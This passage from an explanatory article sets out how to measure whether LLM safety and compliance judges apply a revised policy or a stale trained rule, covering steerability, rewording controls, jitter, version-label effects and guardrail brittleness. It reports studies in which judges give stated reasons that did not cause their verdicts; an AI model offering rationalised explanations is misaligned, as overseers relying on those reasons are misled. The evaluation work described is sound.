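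Real results are rarely as clear as those in the table. Suppose a judge gets 2 of 50 changed cases right with no policy, 3 with the name and date, 31 with the new text, 30 with both texts, and 44 with neutral labels. Adding the new text corrected 29 verdicts, so much of the problem was that the judge lacked the rule. Neutral labels corrected another 13, where the judge had the rule but didn't apply it.

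Because every run uses the same cases, the evaluator can count how many verdicts changed in each direction and compare the two counts with an exact McNemar test. The increase from 31 to 44 might consist of 13 gains and no losses. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about once in 4,000 tests. The increase might also consist of 19 gains and 6 losses, a split that chance would produce about once in 70 tests. In that case, the neutral labels created some new errors.

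### The standard a judge applies without a policy

Alloula and colleagues ran much of this series on 13 judges, ten of them general models and three with extra training for safety classification. The models, which include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard, date from 2024 to March 2026, so none is among the newest. The judges assessed whether requests to a chatbot were safe. The base policy covers five topics, including misinformation, self-harm and hate, and treats a request as unsafe if its severity is high. Neutral information about a topic has low severity.

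Removing this policy from the prompt changed average accuracy by at most about 0.02 on any of the three datasets, probably because the base policy resembles the standards the judges had learned in training. Large developers agree on much of what counts as unsafe, and several helped write a shared list of 13 hazard categories.

This result undermines a common way of checking judges. A developer who puts a conventional policy in the prompt and finds that the judge agrees with human labels can't tell whether the judge used the policy, because it would have scored about as well without it. In the marketplace, a high score under the old version, with the old text in the prompt, wouldn't show whether the judge will follow the new version.

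### Context-sensitivity and steerability

Alloula and colleagues define two measures of how a judge responds to its prompt. Context-sensitivity is the share of verdicts that change when the prompt also contains an explanation *c* of something in the request, under the same policy *s*:

Sens = (1 / N) × Σ 1{ f(xᵢ + cᵢ | s) ≠ f(xᵢ | s) }

Steerability is the share that change when a different policy *s′* replaces *s* and the request stays the same:

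Steer = (1 / N) × Σ 1{ f(xᵢ | s′) ≠ f(xᵢ | s) }

The expression in braces equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. In the earlier notation, an explanation can change *h*, the judge's description of the item. A new policy should change *g*, which maps that description to a verdict, so lag depends mostly on how steerable the judge is.

The test used two altered versions of the base policy. One loosened the rule on self-harm, making any mention safe, and tightened the rule on sexual content, making any mention unsafe. The other made every mention of the five topics unsafe, including neutral information. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the altered policies required over 15% to change. Accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

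Some of those 39 changes may also have been wrong, because the formula counts a change in any direction. If 15 of 100 requests are changed cases, a judge that corrects five of the 15 has a steerability of 5%, and so does a judge that gets all 15 wrong and reverses five verdicts that should have stayed the same. The formula doesn't account for jitter either. Anyone using steerability to measure lag should calculate it separately for changed and unchanged cases.

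A judge that responded to one altered policy tended to respond to the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Neither steerability nor context-sensitivity correlated reliably with accuracy, so an accurate judge may still be a poor choice for a policy that changes often.

The judges responded better to information they lacked. NovelPrompts, a dataset written for the study, contains 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, a date chosen because many of the judges' training cutoffs are close to it. One prompt uses "learn Chinese" as an insult to underperforming athletes, implying that they may soon have to play in China. Explaining such terms raised the average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Explaining regional terms in the multilingual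 requests did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already had this information.

Some judges also reached an F1 of up to 67% on NovelPrompts without any help, compared with about 48% for calling every prompt unsafe. Alloula and colleagues suggest that these models had seen the new terms in training after all, or could guess from the rest of the sentence. Both explanations are plausible, since several of the models came out more than a year after July 2024, and a prompt can sound suspicious even if one word in it is unfamiliar. This is another reason for a test of lag to check each revision against each judge instead of relying on one date for all judges.

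### What neutral labels show about the cause

When Alloula and colleagues asked the judges to answer "1" or "2" and removed all mention of safety, steerability more than doubled. Accuracy under the base policy was about the same with the numeric labels as with the original ones. The researchers conclude that the judges understood both the requests and the altered policies, and that the judges' internal boundary between safe and unsafe is hard to move.

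The prompts also differ in structure, not only in their labels. The safety prompt defines "unsafe" through levels of severity, and in the altered versions self-harm, for example, is always low severity. A judge has to accept that odd premise before it can work out the verdict. The neutral prompt states, topic by topic, which requests belong in each category. That layout may be easier to follow when a policy is unusual, even if it makes no difference for a familiar one. Two more runs would help separate the effects of layout and labels. One would use the topic-by-topic layout with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and the other would use severity levels with the labels "1" and "2".

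The gains in accuracy are also much less impressive than the doubling. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe items and the accuracy on unsafe items, so guessing scores 50%. "With answers" means the judges also had the chatbot's answer to each request.

| Dataset | First altered policy, safety labels | First altered policy, neutral labels | Second altered policy, safety labels | Second altered policy, neutral labels |
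|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Multilingual, with answers | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| NovelPrompts | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| NovelPrompts, with answers | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Sorry-Bench, with answers | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

Neutral labels improved eight of the ten scores, but the median change was only 2 points, and one score fell by 19 points to the level of guessing. Accuracy rose by more than 10 points under the first altered policy on the multilingual requests, which fits the idea that familiar labels were lowering the judges' accuracy. Elsewhere, many of the extra changes must have been mistakes, or corrections offset by new errors.

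A control with an absurd policy gives better evidence that the judges can follow instructions. The policy defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe. On 240 invented chatbot exchanges, most judges were more than 95% accurate, although Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron judge did much worse. So most of the judges could apply an unfamiliar definition of "unsafe" when nothing in their training conflicted with it.

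The judges also applied the same policy to the multilingual requests. Many of these requests are harmful, but none mention sport, so the correct verdict was always "safe". Most judges managed this too, but the two Claude models, Cohere's Tiny Aya and the Nemotron judge made mistakes on more than 15% of the requests.

Most of the judges completely set aside their trained standard when the policy was about a different subject, which counts somewhat against the view that they can't do so. They had more trouble when the policy looked familiar and differed in one or two rules. Perhaps a familiar policy prompts them to apply the trained standard, or perhaps the sports rule is just simpler. Real revisions usually change a few clauses of a familiar text, so their results are likely to be closer to those for the altered policies than to those for ball sports.

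For the marketplace, the neutral-label run can therefore show that a judge is able to apply the six-year limit. If verdicts improve on the changed cases and stay the same on the unchanged ones, the judge had the rule and wasn't applying it. Testing whether the labels themselves were the cause requires the two extra runs.

### Conflict with what the judge already believes

Judges that grade factual answers have a similar problem. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. When the replacement was a random wrong answer, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It typically erred by rejecting a candidate that matched the new reference.

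The gap between original and swapped references almost disappeared when the swapped reference was the answer the judge itself would have given. Lee and colleagues infer that the judges could follow the instructions and failed because the reference conflicted with their knowledge. But in this part of the experiment, the original references contradicted the judges' own answers, and the judges followed them about as well as the swapped ones, so conflict alone is not enough to cause the failure. The judge's confidence probably matters too, since a judge that gets a question wrong may not have been sure of its answer. The judges also accepted swapped references more often for facts that change quickly than for stable ones.

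If this carries over to policies, a judge should be least likely to follow a revision when the old rule stood for many years and appears often in its training data. The run without a policy roughly indicates which rules these are. An evaluator could check whether the new text has less effect on clauses where the judge always gives the old verdict in that run than on clauses where its verdicts vary.

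The problem varies greatly between models. GPT-5, from 2025, lost less than 3 points on every dataset. With plausible wrong references, which resemble a real revision more than random ones do, GPT-4o lost between 8 and 22 points. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.

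Despite GPT-5's result, newer models may still fail to follow the text they receive. On the image policies of PolicyShiftBench, described earlier, GPT-5.4 answered both halves of a pair correctly less than half the time. Those tasks also require the judge to recognise what is in an image, so not every failure there is a failure to apply the policy. Song and colleagues report that reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5-35B's paired score on these tasks from 18.6 to 29.8. Evaluators should therefore test a judge with the same reasoning setting it will have in use.

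### When a version history causes stale verdicts

In the cases so far, the old rule came from the judge's training, but it can also come from the prompt. Some judges receive a record of which documents have replaced which, and these records are often incomplete.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, November 2026) tested what happens when the record omits a replacement. The study used 48 internet technical standards (RFCs) that newer RFCs had replaced. The judges reviewed answers to questions of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this?" Checking citations is simpler than deciding whether content complies with a policy, but both tasks depend on knowing which version is in force.

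Each replacement of an old RFC by a new one gave three answers. One was wrong, called a fault, and cited the old RFC after it had been replaced. The other two were correct. One cited the new RFC, and the other cited the old RFC at a date before the new one existed. A fourth answer, the decoy, was also correct because it cited an older RFC that a newer one had amended but not replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but Shah and colleagues removed any sentence in the summaries that mentioned the replacement, so the judges had to infer it.

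With a correct record in the prompt, all four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup in the record would have done the same, so we learn little about the judges from this result. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated RFCs as still in force. Each cell in the table shows how many of those 24 faults the judge caught, followed in brackets by how many of the 48 decoys it wrongly flagged as out of date.

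| Judge | No record | Record lists the RFC as "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 (6) | 1 (0) | 6 (0) | 18 (4) | 22 (6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 (8) | 9 (0) | 10 (0) | 24 (10) | 23 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 (9) | 9 (4) | 11 (5) | 17 (9) | 17 (7) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 (6) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 2 (1) | 5 (1) |

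Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The third column of results is perhaps the most worrying, because "no replacement recorded" is true, yet the omission alone made the judges overlook what they could otherwise work out from the two documents.

A warning restored most of the lost catches for three judges, but with so few cases the change was statistically significant only for Gemini and GPT-5.5. The warning also brought back the false alarms on decoys. The record was right about every decoy, so weighing it against the documents should not have led a judge to flag more of them. Shah and colleagues therefore think that the warning made the judges switch from relying on the record to relying on the documents. Some of the false alarms are arguable, since a few decoys are amendments that introduce a new version of a protocol, and a reader might well prefer to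 cite the newer document.

A second random choice of deletions gave similar results, with Gemini falling from 22 to 4 and Claude from 19 to 12. The two sets share 12 replacements, so the finding is based on 36 in total, all from one collection. Most of the new RFCs have almost the same title as the old ones, which makes a replacement fairly easy to spot. Successive versions of a platform's policy usually have similar titles too, but contract amendments often don't, so a judge might catch few outdated citations in contracts even without a record.

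It is unclear why the judges deferred to the record. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the record was incomplete, so trusting it was reasonable. The status line was also short and close to the task, while recognizing the replacement took some inference. A later run gave the judges the option to report that the record conflicted with the documents. Gemini did so on 14 of the 24 faults, so it had often been able to detect a conflict that it had not reported before. The others used the option three times at most.

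For the marketplace, this means that a version history can cause stale verdicts. Suppose the prompt contains both policy versions and a software-compiled change log with no entry for 1 March. A judge that would have applied the six-year limit without the log may apply the ban instead. Replacing the model wouldn't help. An evaluator should check the log against the published versions, and run the changed cases with the log, without it, and with the relevant entry removed. If the evaluator adds a warning about gaps in the log to the prompt, they should count the errors it causes on rules that haven't changed.

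### Scoring by stated reason

Shah and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the judge named the cited document and objected because it had been replaced. This requirement mattered most on correct answers. When Claude had both documents but no record, it objected to 19 of the 48 answers that cited the new RFC, but never because it thought the document was out of date. Counting every objection would have wrongly suggested that Claude confused the versions. In an earlier pilot, Gemini saw only the citation and objected to all 24 faults, but gave the right reason for only 11.

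In the marketplace, the judge's stated reason for rejecting the four-year-old seat can help to separate use of the old ban from a slip.

| Reason for rejecting the four-year-old seat | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Used car seats are prohibited | The judge applied the old rule |
| The seat is more than six years old | The judge has the new rule and misread the age |
| The listing lacks some required detail | The judge applied another clause, perhaps wrongly |
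| Second-hand safety equipment is risky | General caution, or the old rule in other words |
| Seats under six years old are allowed | The judge reasoned correctly and returned the wrong verdict |

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 20 seats. It cites the ban in 12 cases, misreads the age in 3 and mentions general risk in 5. An evaluator who sees only the verdicts can't rule out that all 20 are stale. An evaluator who also reads the reasons can narrow the number to between 12 and 17, depending on how many of the 5 general-risk cases they count as stale.

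The evaluator should write the categories before the run, and someone who doesn't know which run an explanation came from should sort the explanations into them. Letting the judge choose its reason from a list is quicker, but if "used seats are banned" is one of the options, the list reveals the old rule in runs that are supposed to leave it out. Asking for a reason can also change the verdict, as step-by-step reasoning did with GPT-4o. Running some cases without asking for a reason would show whether the verdicts stay the same.

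Checking the judge's stated reasons doesn't remove the need for cases dated before the revision. In the same pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults and gave as its reason that the document had been replaced. But it raised a similar objection to 43 of the 48 answers that cited the old RFC before its replacement existed, so it was objecting to old documents regardless of the answer's date. With two worked examples in the prompt, it made this mistake only five times.

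### When the stated reason is not the real cause

A judge can give a sensible explanation that played no part in its verdict. In the experiment with answers from "1950" and "2025", the explanations hardly ever mentioned the dates that had influenced the models' choices. On creative writing, Marioriyad and colleagues found no mention of the dates from four of the six models, and mentions in 1% and 5% of explanations from the other two. On factual questions, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the dates about half the time, but the dates still influenced their choices.

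*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls this tendency rationalisation bias, and proposes testing for it by changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the verdict and explanation both stay the same. In a marketplace listing, the evaluator could change the seller's name or the colour of the seat. If the judge cites the six-year limit for a grey seat but general risk for an otherwise identical blue one, its reasons aren't reliable.

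As noted earlier, a judge can quote the six-year limit from its prompt regardless of what decided the verdict. But if it cites a complete ban that isn't in its prompt, the ban must have come from its training or a guess, so that reason is better evidence of the rule it applied. In the run with both texts, the judge could have copied either rule, so citing the ban is no longer better evidence than citing the limit.

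Researchers can examine an open-weight judge's internal activations instead of relying on its explanation. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of 50 judges that compared pairs of answers. On a benchmark where the worse answer looks better, the judges' verdicts matched human labels 46% of the time, and the probes matched them 85% of the time. The probes still reached 69% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. So the judges often contained information that would have led to the right verdict, but Mukherjee and Sitaram note that they haven't shown whether the judges used it.

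The method may help less with compliance verdicts, because the probes had no advantage over the judges' own verdicts when judges scored one answer at a time against a written standard, which is closer to applying a policy. A probe for the marketplace would also need controls, because one that separates seats under six years old from older ones may only be detecting the seat's age, which a judge can represent internally without having learned the new rule.

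## Checking that verdicts respond to the rule and not to its wording

A judge might reject the four-year-old car seat under the old policy and allow it under the new one for reasons other than the change in the rule. Judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt, so the verdict might have changed anyway. The new wording might also have changed it, because rule-makers rarely edit only the clause they mean to change. They also tidy sentences, move exceptions and add a date at the top, and any of these edits can affect a verdict.

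Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier on the text of grading criteria, and it predicted a small judge's verdicts better than chance without seeing the answers. This is probably partly because some criteria are harder to meet, but an evaluator still has to rule out the possibility that the judge is reacting to the wording itself.

### Three controls

| Control | Example for the marketplace | What should happen |
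|---|---|---|
| Run the identical prompt again | The new policy, twice | No verdict changes |
| Reword the policy and keep its meaning | "Only used car seats under six years old are allowed" becomes "Used car seats are prohibited, except those under six years old" | Verdicts change no more often than between identical runs |
| Change the rule in a known direction | Raise the age limit from six years to eight | Seats aged six or seven become allowed and nothing else changes |

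A judge that ignores the policy can pass the first two controls, so the evaluator needs the third to show that the judge uses the text. A real wording-only revision can serve as the second control. In *NitiBench+*, such amendments to Thai law had almost no effect on the models' scores.

### Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning

Weng and colleagues ran all three controls on their AI judges, which label the actions of AI agents "safe" or "unsafe". The safety policy has six criteria, on matters such as fraud, illegal activity and sharing user data without authorisation. They took 300 records of agents' actions from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge, both public benchmarks. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and the other judges received 200 or 300 each.

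A model that was not among the judges rewrote the policy in five ways. Three keep the meaning. One restructures sentences, one substitutes synonyms, and one moves exceptions to a section at the front. The other two alter the meaning slightly, one by softening "must not" to "should avoid" and the other by describing safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour.

Three annotators compared rewrites with the original on six dimensions:

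- how strong the obligation is
- which behaviour it covers
- which exceptions apply
- who has to justify an action
- what the verdict should be when the facts are uncertain
- how serious a risk has to be

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six dimensions unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% of the rewrites meant to be equivalent passed, and the researchers replaced the rest until all passed.

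This standard is demanding, but it may not catch every change in meaning. The annotators also found no change on any dimension in 30% of the rewrites that were meant to alter the policy. One published synonym rewrite replaces "private information" with "confidential data" and "authorization" with "consent", and a lawyer would probably object to both. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore reflect small differences in meaning.

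### Why jitter has to be subtracted

To measure jitter, Weng and colleagues ran each prompt three times at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output most predictable, and counted how often two runs disagreed. They call a changed verdict a flip and define

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that flip under a rewrite − jitter

Moving the exceptions flipped about 9.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, but 6.8% changed even when the prompt stayed the same. The excess is 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 5.7, so moving the exceptions may have had no effect. Substituting synonyms flipped about 6.2% of verdicts, slightly fewer than changed between identical runs.

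The table gives jitter as a percentage and the excess for each rewrite in percentage points.

| Judge | Jitter | Sentences restructured | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | All three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
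| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

If the jitter weren't subtracted, GPT-5.4-mini would look much less stable than Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 7.9% of verdicts flipping against 4.3%. Subtracting it reverses the order. Without the subtraction, DeepSeek and Gemini would come out slightly higher than GPT-5.4-mini, at 8.5% and 8.7%, so Weng and colleagues' own figures don't quite support their claim that GPT-5.4-mini would appear the least stable of the four smaller judges.

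For Claude and DeepSeek, moving exceptions had the largest effect. In one case, an agent had republished an article from a public health website. DeepSeek called this safe in all three runs with the original policy, matching both human labels. With the exceptions moved to the front, it called the same action unsafe because the agent had not verified its authorisation to republish. DeepSeek's 9.1-point figure is fairly uncertain, with an interval from 3.2 to 14.6. For Gemini, restructuring sentences had the largest effect. Gemini also often returned output that the software could not read, and counting every such failure as a flip would raise its overall excess from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

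These figures come from one short English policy, and a real policy may have hundreds of clauses. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini had the largest excess (6.1 points) and Claude Haiku 4.5 the smallest (0.5). In a later repeat with the original policy, Gemini's excess was 3.2 points instead of 7.6, possibly because Google had updated the model. An evaluator should therefore run the controls on the policy in use and at the same time as the main test.

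### When subtraction hides an effect

Subtracting jitter can make a noisy judge look stable. Let *p* be the probability that a judge prohibits a certain listing under the original wording, and *q* the probability under the rewrite. One run with each wording gives different verdicts with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs with the original wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The excess is the difference:

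(q − p)(1 − 2p)

If *p* is 0.5, the excess is zero whatever *q* is. A judge could decide at random under the original wording and prohibit the listing every time under the rewrite, and the formula would show no effect of wording. Rerunning both wordings and subtracting their average jitter gives (p − q)², which is 0.25 in this example. Comparing the share of "prohibited" verdicts under each wording, here 50% and 100%, also shows the direction of the effect.

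In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same tasks under two differently worded instructions. On factual questions with yes-or-no answers, rewording lowered a judge's agreement with itself by an average of 5.7 percentage points more than repeating the identical prompt did. They did not interpret results where a judge agreed with itself on fewer than 90% of identical prompts, which excluded 11 of 98 results.

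Their test of Claude Haiku 4.5 shows why. When they called the model directly, it answered every factual question consistently, and the measured drop from rewording was 4.4 points. When they ran it through software for AI agents, its answers were consistent only 91% of the time, and the measured drop shrank to 1 point. The judge was less stable but appeared less sensitive to wording. An evaluator should therefore measure jitter in the same software that the marketplace will use.

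The 90% threshold also casts doubt on a comparison by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*. They reversed a five-point scale so that 1 meant excellent, then converted the scores back. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 each gave the same score in both directions for about 81% of summaries. With the scale unchanged, Gemma reproduced its own scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 86.2%, so reversal lowered agreement by 16.9 points for Gemma and 4.2 for GPT-5.4. The 81% figures alone don't show this difference, but GPT-5.4's 86.2% is below the threshold, so noise may account for some of its apparent advantage.

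### Exceptions and negations in newer judges

Revisions often turn a condition into an exception, or a requirement into a prohibition. In October 2026, Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested whether such rewording changes verdicts, using rules for how a counsellor should behave in a support conversation. Six inexpensive judges read the rules in Korean and English. They changed 11–15% of their verdicts when the same rule appeared in another form, depending on the language and the type of rewording.

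On short test conversations with English rules, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 10.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers ran as a reference with reasoning on, changed between 0% and 3.5% of its verdicts, depending on the language and the form. These are raw rates with no jitter subtracted. Claude wrote all the test material and no person reviewed it, so the Claude judges may have had an advantage. Even so, the results suggest that the weakness is much smaller in at least one recent model.

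In one case, a Korean rule prohibited the counsellor from finishing without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but applied the rule backwards and returned "violated". A judge that reversed the car seat exception in this way would prohibit the four-year-old seat, and its verdict would look stale.

People are not perfectly consistent either. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave ten people reworded instructions for rating answers, and their agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa. For five AI judges, agreement fell from 0.89 with a fixed prompt to an average of 0.40 across rewordings in the main results. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are mostly old models. The rewordings were also looser than Weng and colleagues' rewrites. For example, "understandable" became "clear and easy to comprehend",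 which is a slightly higher standard. To set a realistic target, an evaluator could test the marketplace's own moderators on both wordings.

### Correct direction and correct size

For the third control, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient version of their policy. The strict version tells the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient version tells it to lean towards "safe". They then calculated a directional ratio:

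directional ratio = flips from "unsafe" to "safe" / all flips

When the policy changed from strict to lenient, between 32% and 71% of verdicts flipped. The ratio was 1 for every judge except GPT-5.4-mini, which had one flip in the wrong direction out of 123. The judges clearly respond to the policy's content. For every judge, the change from strict to lenient flipped at least three times as many verdicts as any meaning-preserving rewrite did. Weng and colleagues' figures therefore don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to rewording as to meaningful changes.

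A high directional ratio doesn't show that the right verdicts changed, because a judge that became more lenient about everything would also have a ratio of 1. The strict and lenient human labels agree on clear cases, so no verdicts on these cases should have flipped if the two policies matched the labellers' standards. DeepSeek flipped its verdict on 102 of 150 clear cases, and even the judges that flipped least did so on about 30% of them. Some of these flips may be legitimate, because the policies were not the same texts that the human labellers used.

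Rules with numbers give a better test because the evaluator can calculate exactly which verdicts should change. Suppose the marketplace has 50 used car seats and 12 of them are six or seven years old. Raising the limit from six years to eight should flip those 12 from "prohibited" to "allowed". A judge that flips 30 fails the test, even though it moved in the right direction, because at least 18 of those verdicts should not have changed.

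### Flips on clear cases and the Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if it occurs on a clear case after a rewrite that kept the meaning. Across the four smaller judges, 18–43% of all flips under the five rewrites were unreasonable. Leaving out the rewrites that moved exceptions lowers the range to 15–34%.

These percentages are hard to compare between judges because a judge with more clear cases has more opportunities to flip them. Half of GPT-5.4-mini's labelled cases were clear, compared with two-thirds for Claude and DeepSeek. The count also includes flips caused by jitter. GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, had no excess flips, yet 31% of its flips fell into the unreasonable group. If its flips had been spread evenly over its cases and the five rewrites, the figure would have been about 40%. Weng and colleagues take the 31% as a sign that greater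 capability does not remove the problem. The 31% could equally be the result of ordinary jitter, which is still a fault in a judge but is unrelated to wording.

The Policy Invariance Score combines the three measures. With *E* as the excess flip rate (or zero if it is negative), *D* as the directional ratio and *U* as the share of unreasonable flips, the score is

PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U))

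GPT-5.6-sol has E = 0 and D = 1, so its score is 1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.54, which Weng and colleagues class as "fragile". GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70 and DeepSeek 0.28.

The researchers acknowledge that the weights reflect their own judgement of how much each failure matters. *U* dominates the score because it is much larger than *E*. Under the second policy, GPT-5.4-mini had the worst excess flip rate but scored 0.64, higher than the 0.57 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the best rate. Because *U* is a share of flips, a judge with only two flips would score zero if both were unreasonable. The researchers also chose the multiplier of 5 so that the worst result would be near zero. With a multiplier of 1, the highest and lowest scores would be 0.94 and 0.81 instead of 0.70 and 0.03. Someone measuring lag should report the three components without the combined score.

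### Version tags and review notes

The most important result for measuring lag comes from a smaller test in which Weng and colleagues left the policy's rules alone and added irrelevant details, such as a version number, a review date and an evaluator's ID. Each judge assessed 200 cases with and without the added details.

| Judge | Verdicts that flipped | From "safe" to "unsafe" | From "unsafe" to "safe" | Jitter in the main test |
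|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5% | 16 | 5 | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 7 | 0 | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9 | 1 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5% | 3 | 2 | 1.1% |

The flip rates include jitter, and subtracting it leaves roughly 4 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3 for Claude, 1 for Gemini and none for DeepSeek. The direction of the flips is more informative, since 35 of the 43 went towards "unsafe". Weng and colleagues suggest that the judges treat version numbers and formal notes as signs of a stricter policy. That is plausible, but random flips could also lean towards "unsafe", because a judge that usually answers "safe" has more "safe" verdicts to flip. Counting the direction of flips between identical runs would show whether chance explains the imbalance.

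A revised policy nearly always carries a new date or version number, so comparing the old and new texts also tests the effect of that label. When Marioriyad and colleagues put date labels on answers, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 percentage points towards the answer labelled as newer, even on factual questions. The comparison therefore needs a separate control for the effect of labelling a policy "revised".

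The evaluator can run the judge on each text with and without the label. For example, the judge might review 50 uncertified batteries, which the revision bans, and 50 four-year-old car seats, which it allows.

| Prompt | Batteries prohibited | Car seats prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Old text, no label | 3 | 48 |
| Old text, labelled "Revised 1 March 2026" | 8 | 49 |
| New text, no label | 38 | 10 |
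| New text, labelled "Revised 1 March 2026" | 43 | 15 |

The judge prohibits 40 more batteries in the last row than in the first. The text accounts for 35 of them and the label for the other 5, but comparing only those two rows would suggest that all 40 came from the new rule. With the car seats, the label adds 5 wrong rejections, which an evaluator could easily mistake for stale verdicts.

When the prompt contains both versions of the policy, the judge needs their effective dates, so the evaluator can't remove the dates. It helps to give both in the same plain format and to avoid words such as "revised" or "updated". The evaluator can also replace the new version with a reworded copy of the old one, keeping the new date. Any excess flips then come from the date or the wording, since the rule hasn't changed.

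### Flips that correct a verdict and flips that spoil it

Like steerability, a flip rate counts verdicts that change from wrong to right together with those that change from right to wrong. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports the two separately for five guardrails, which are judges that screen requests to a chatbot and its answers. The five were three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models, all now old. The researchers added harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests. These passages should not have affected the verdicts.

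On average, 10.9% of verdicts on the requests flipped, and 72% of those flips changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one. For the chatbots' answers, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. The researchers checked 150 of these flips by hand and found that 64% had made a correct verdict incorrect. They did not subtract jitter from any of these rates.

Added text can also correct a guardrail's errors. When She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests, about 14% of verdicts flipped, and only 33% of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The passages seem to have pushed the guardrails towards "safe" in both tests, which causes errors on harmful requests and corrects them on harmless ones. Whether the added text helps or hurts overall therefore depends largely on which requests the evaluator includes.

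In the marketplace, a "revised" label that pushes a judge towards "prohibited" would have the same kind of effect in the opposite direction. It would correct verdicts on uncertified batteries and introduce errors on four-year-old seats. With equal numbers of each, accuracy could stay the same even though many verdicts changed. The evaluator should therefore count the verdicts that become right and those that become wrong, separately for loosened rules, tightened rules, unchanged cases that the policy allows and unchanged cases that it prohibits.

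## Calculating how many wrong verdicts come from the old rule

Once the controls are done, the evaluator has an error rate for changed cases and another for unchanged cases. Some errors on the changed cases are ones the judge would have made anyway. A formula removes these and estimates the staleness share, which is the share of changed cases on which the judge applies the old rule.

### Deriving the formula

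Let *w* be the error rate on changed cases, *e* the ordinary error rate and *s* the staleness share. A judge can get a changed case wrong in two ways. It can apply the new rule and make an ordinary error, which happens with probability (1 − s)e. Or it can apply the old rule correctly, which happens with probability s(1 − e). Adding the two gives

w = (1 − s)e + s(1 − e) = e + s(1 − 2e)

and solving for *s* gives

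s = (w − e) / (1 − 2e)

The judge in the first section got 48 of 50 changed cases wrong and had an ordinary error rate of 4%. Its staleness share is (0.96 − 0.04) / 0.92 = 1, so it applied the old rule every time. Subtracting 4% from 96% would give 92%, which is too low because a judge that applies the old rule sometimes makes an error and reaches the right verdict.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

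- The judge applies either the old or the new version to each changed case, and not some third standard.
- Ordinary errors are as likely when it applies the old rule as when it applies the new one.
- Ordinary errors are as common on changed cases as on unchanged ones.
- The answer key is correct and leaves out contested cases.
- The ordinary error rate is below 50%. At exactly 50% the judge is guessing, and its verdicts reveal nothing about the rule.

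The third assumption matters most and is the hardest to check, because nobody can distinguish ordinary errors on changed cases from stale verdicts.

### Errors that lean in one direction

Many judges make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose the marketplace's judge wrongly bans 12% of allowed items (*a*) and wrongly allows 4% of banned ones (*b*), measured on 100 unchanged cases of each kind.

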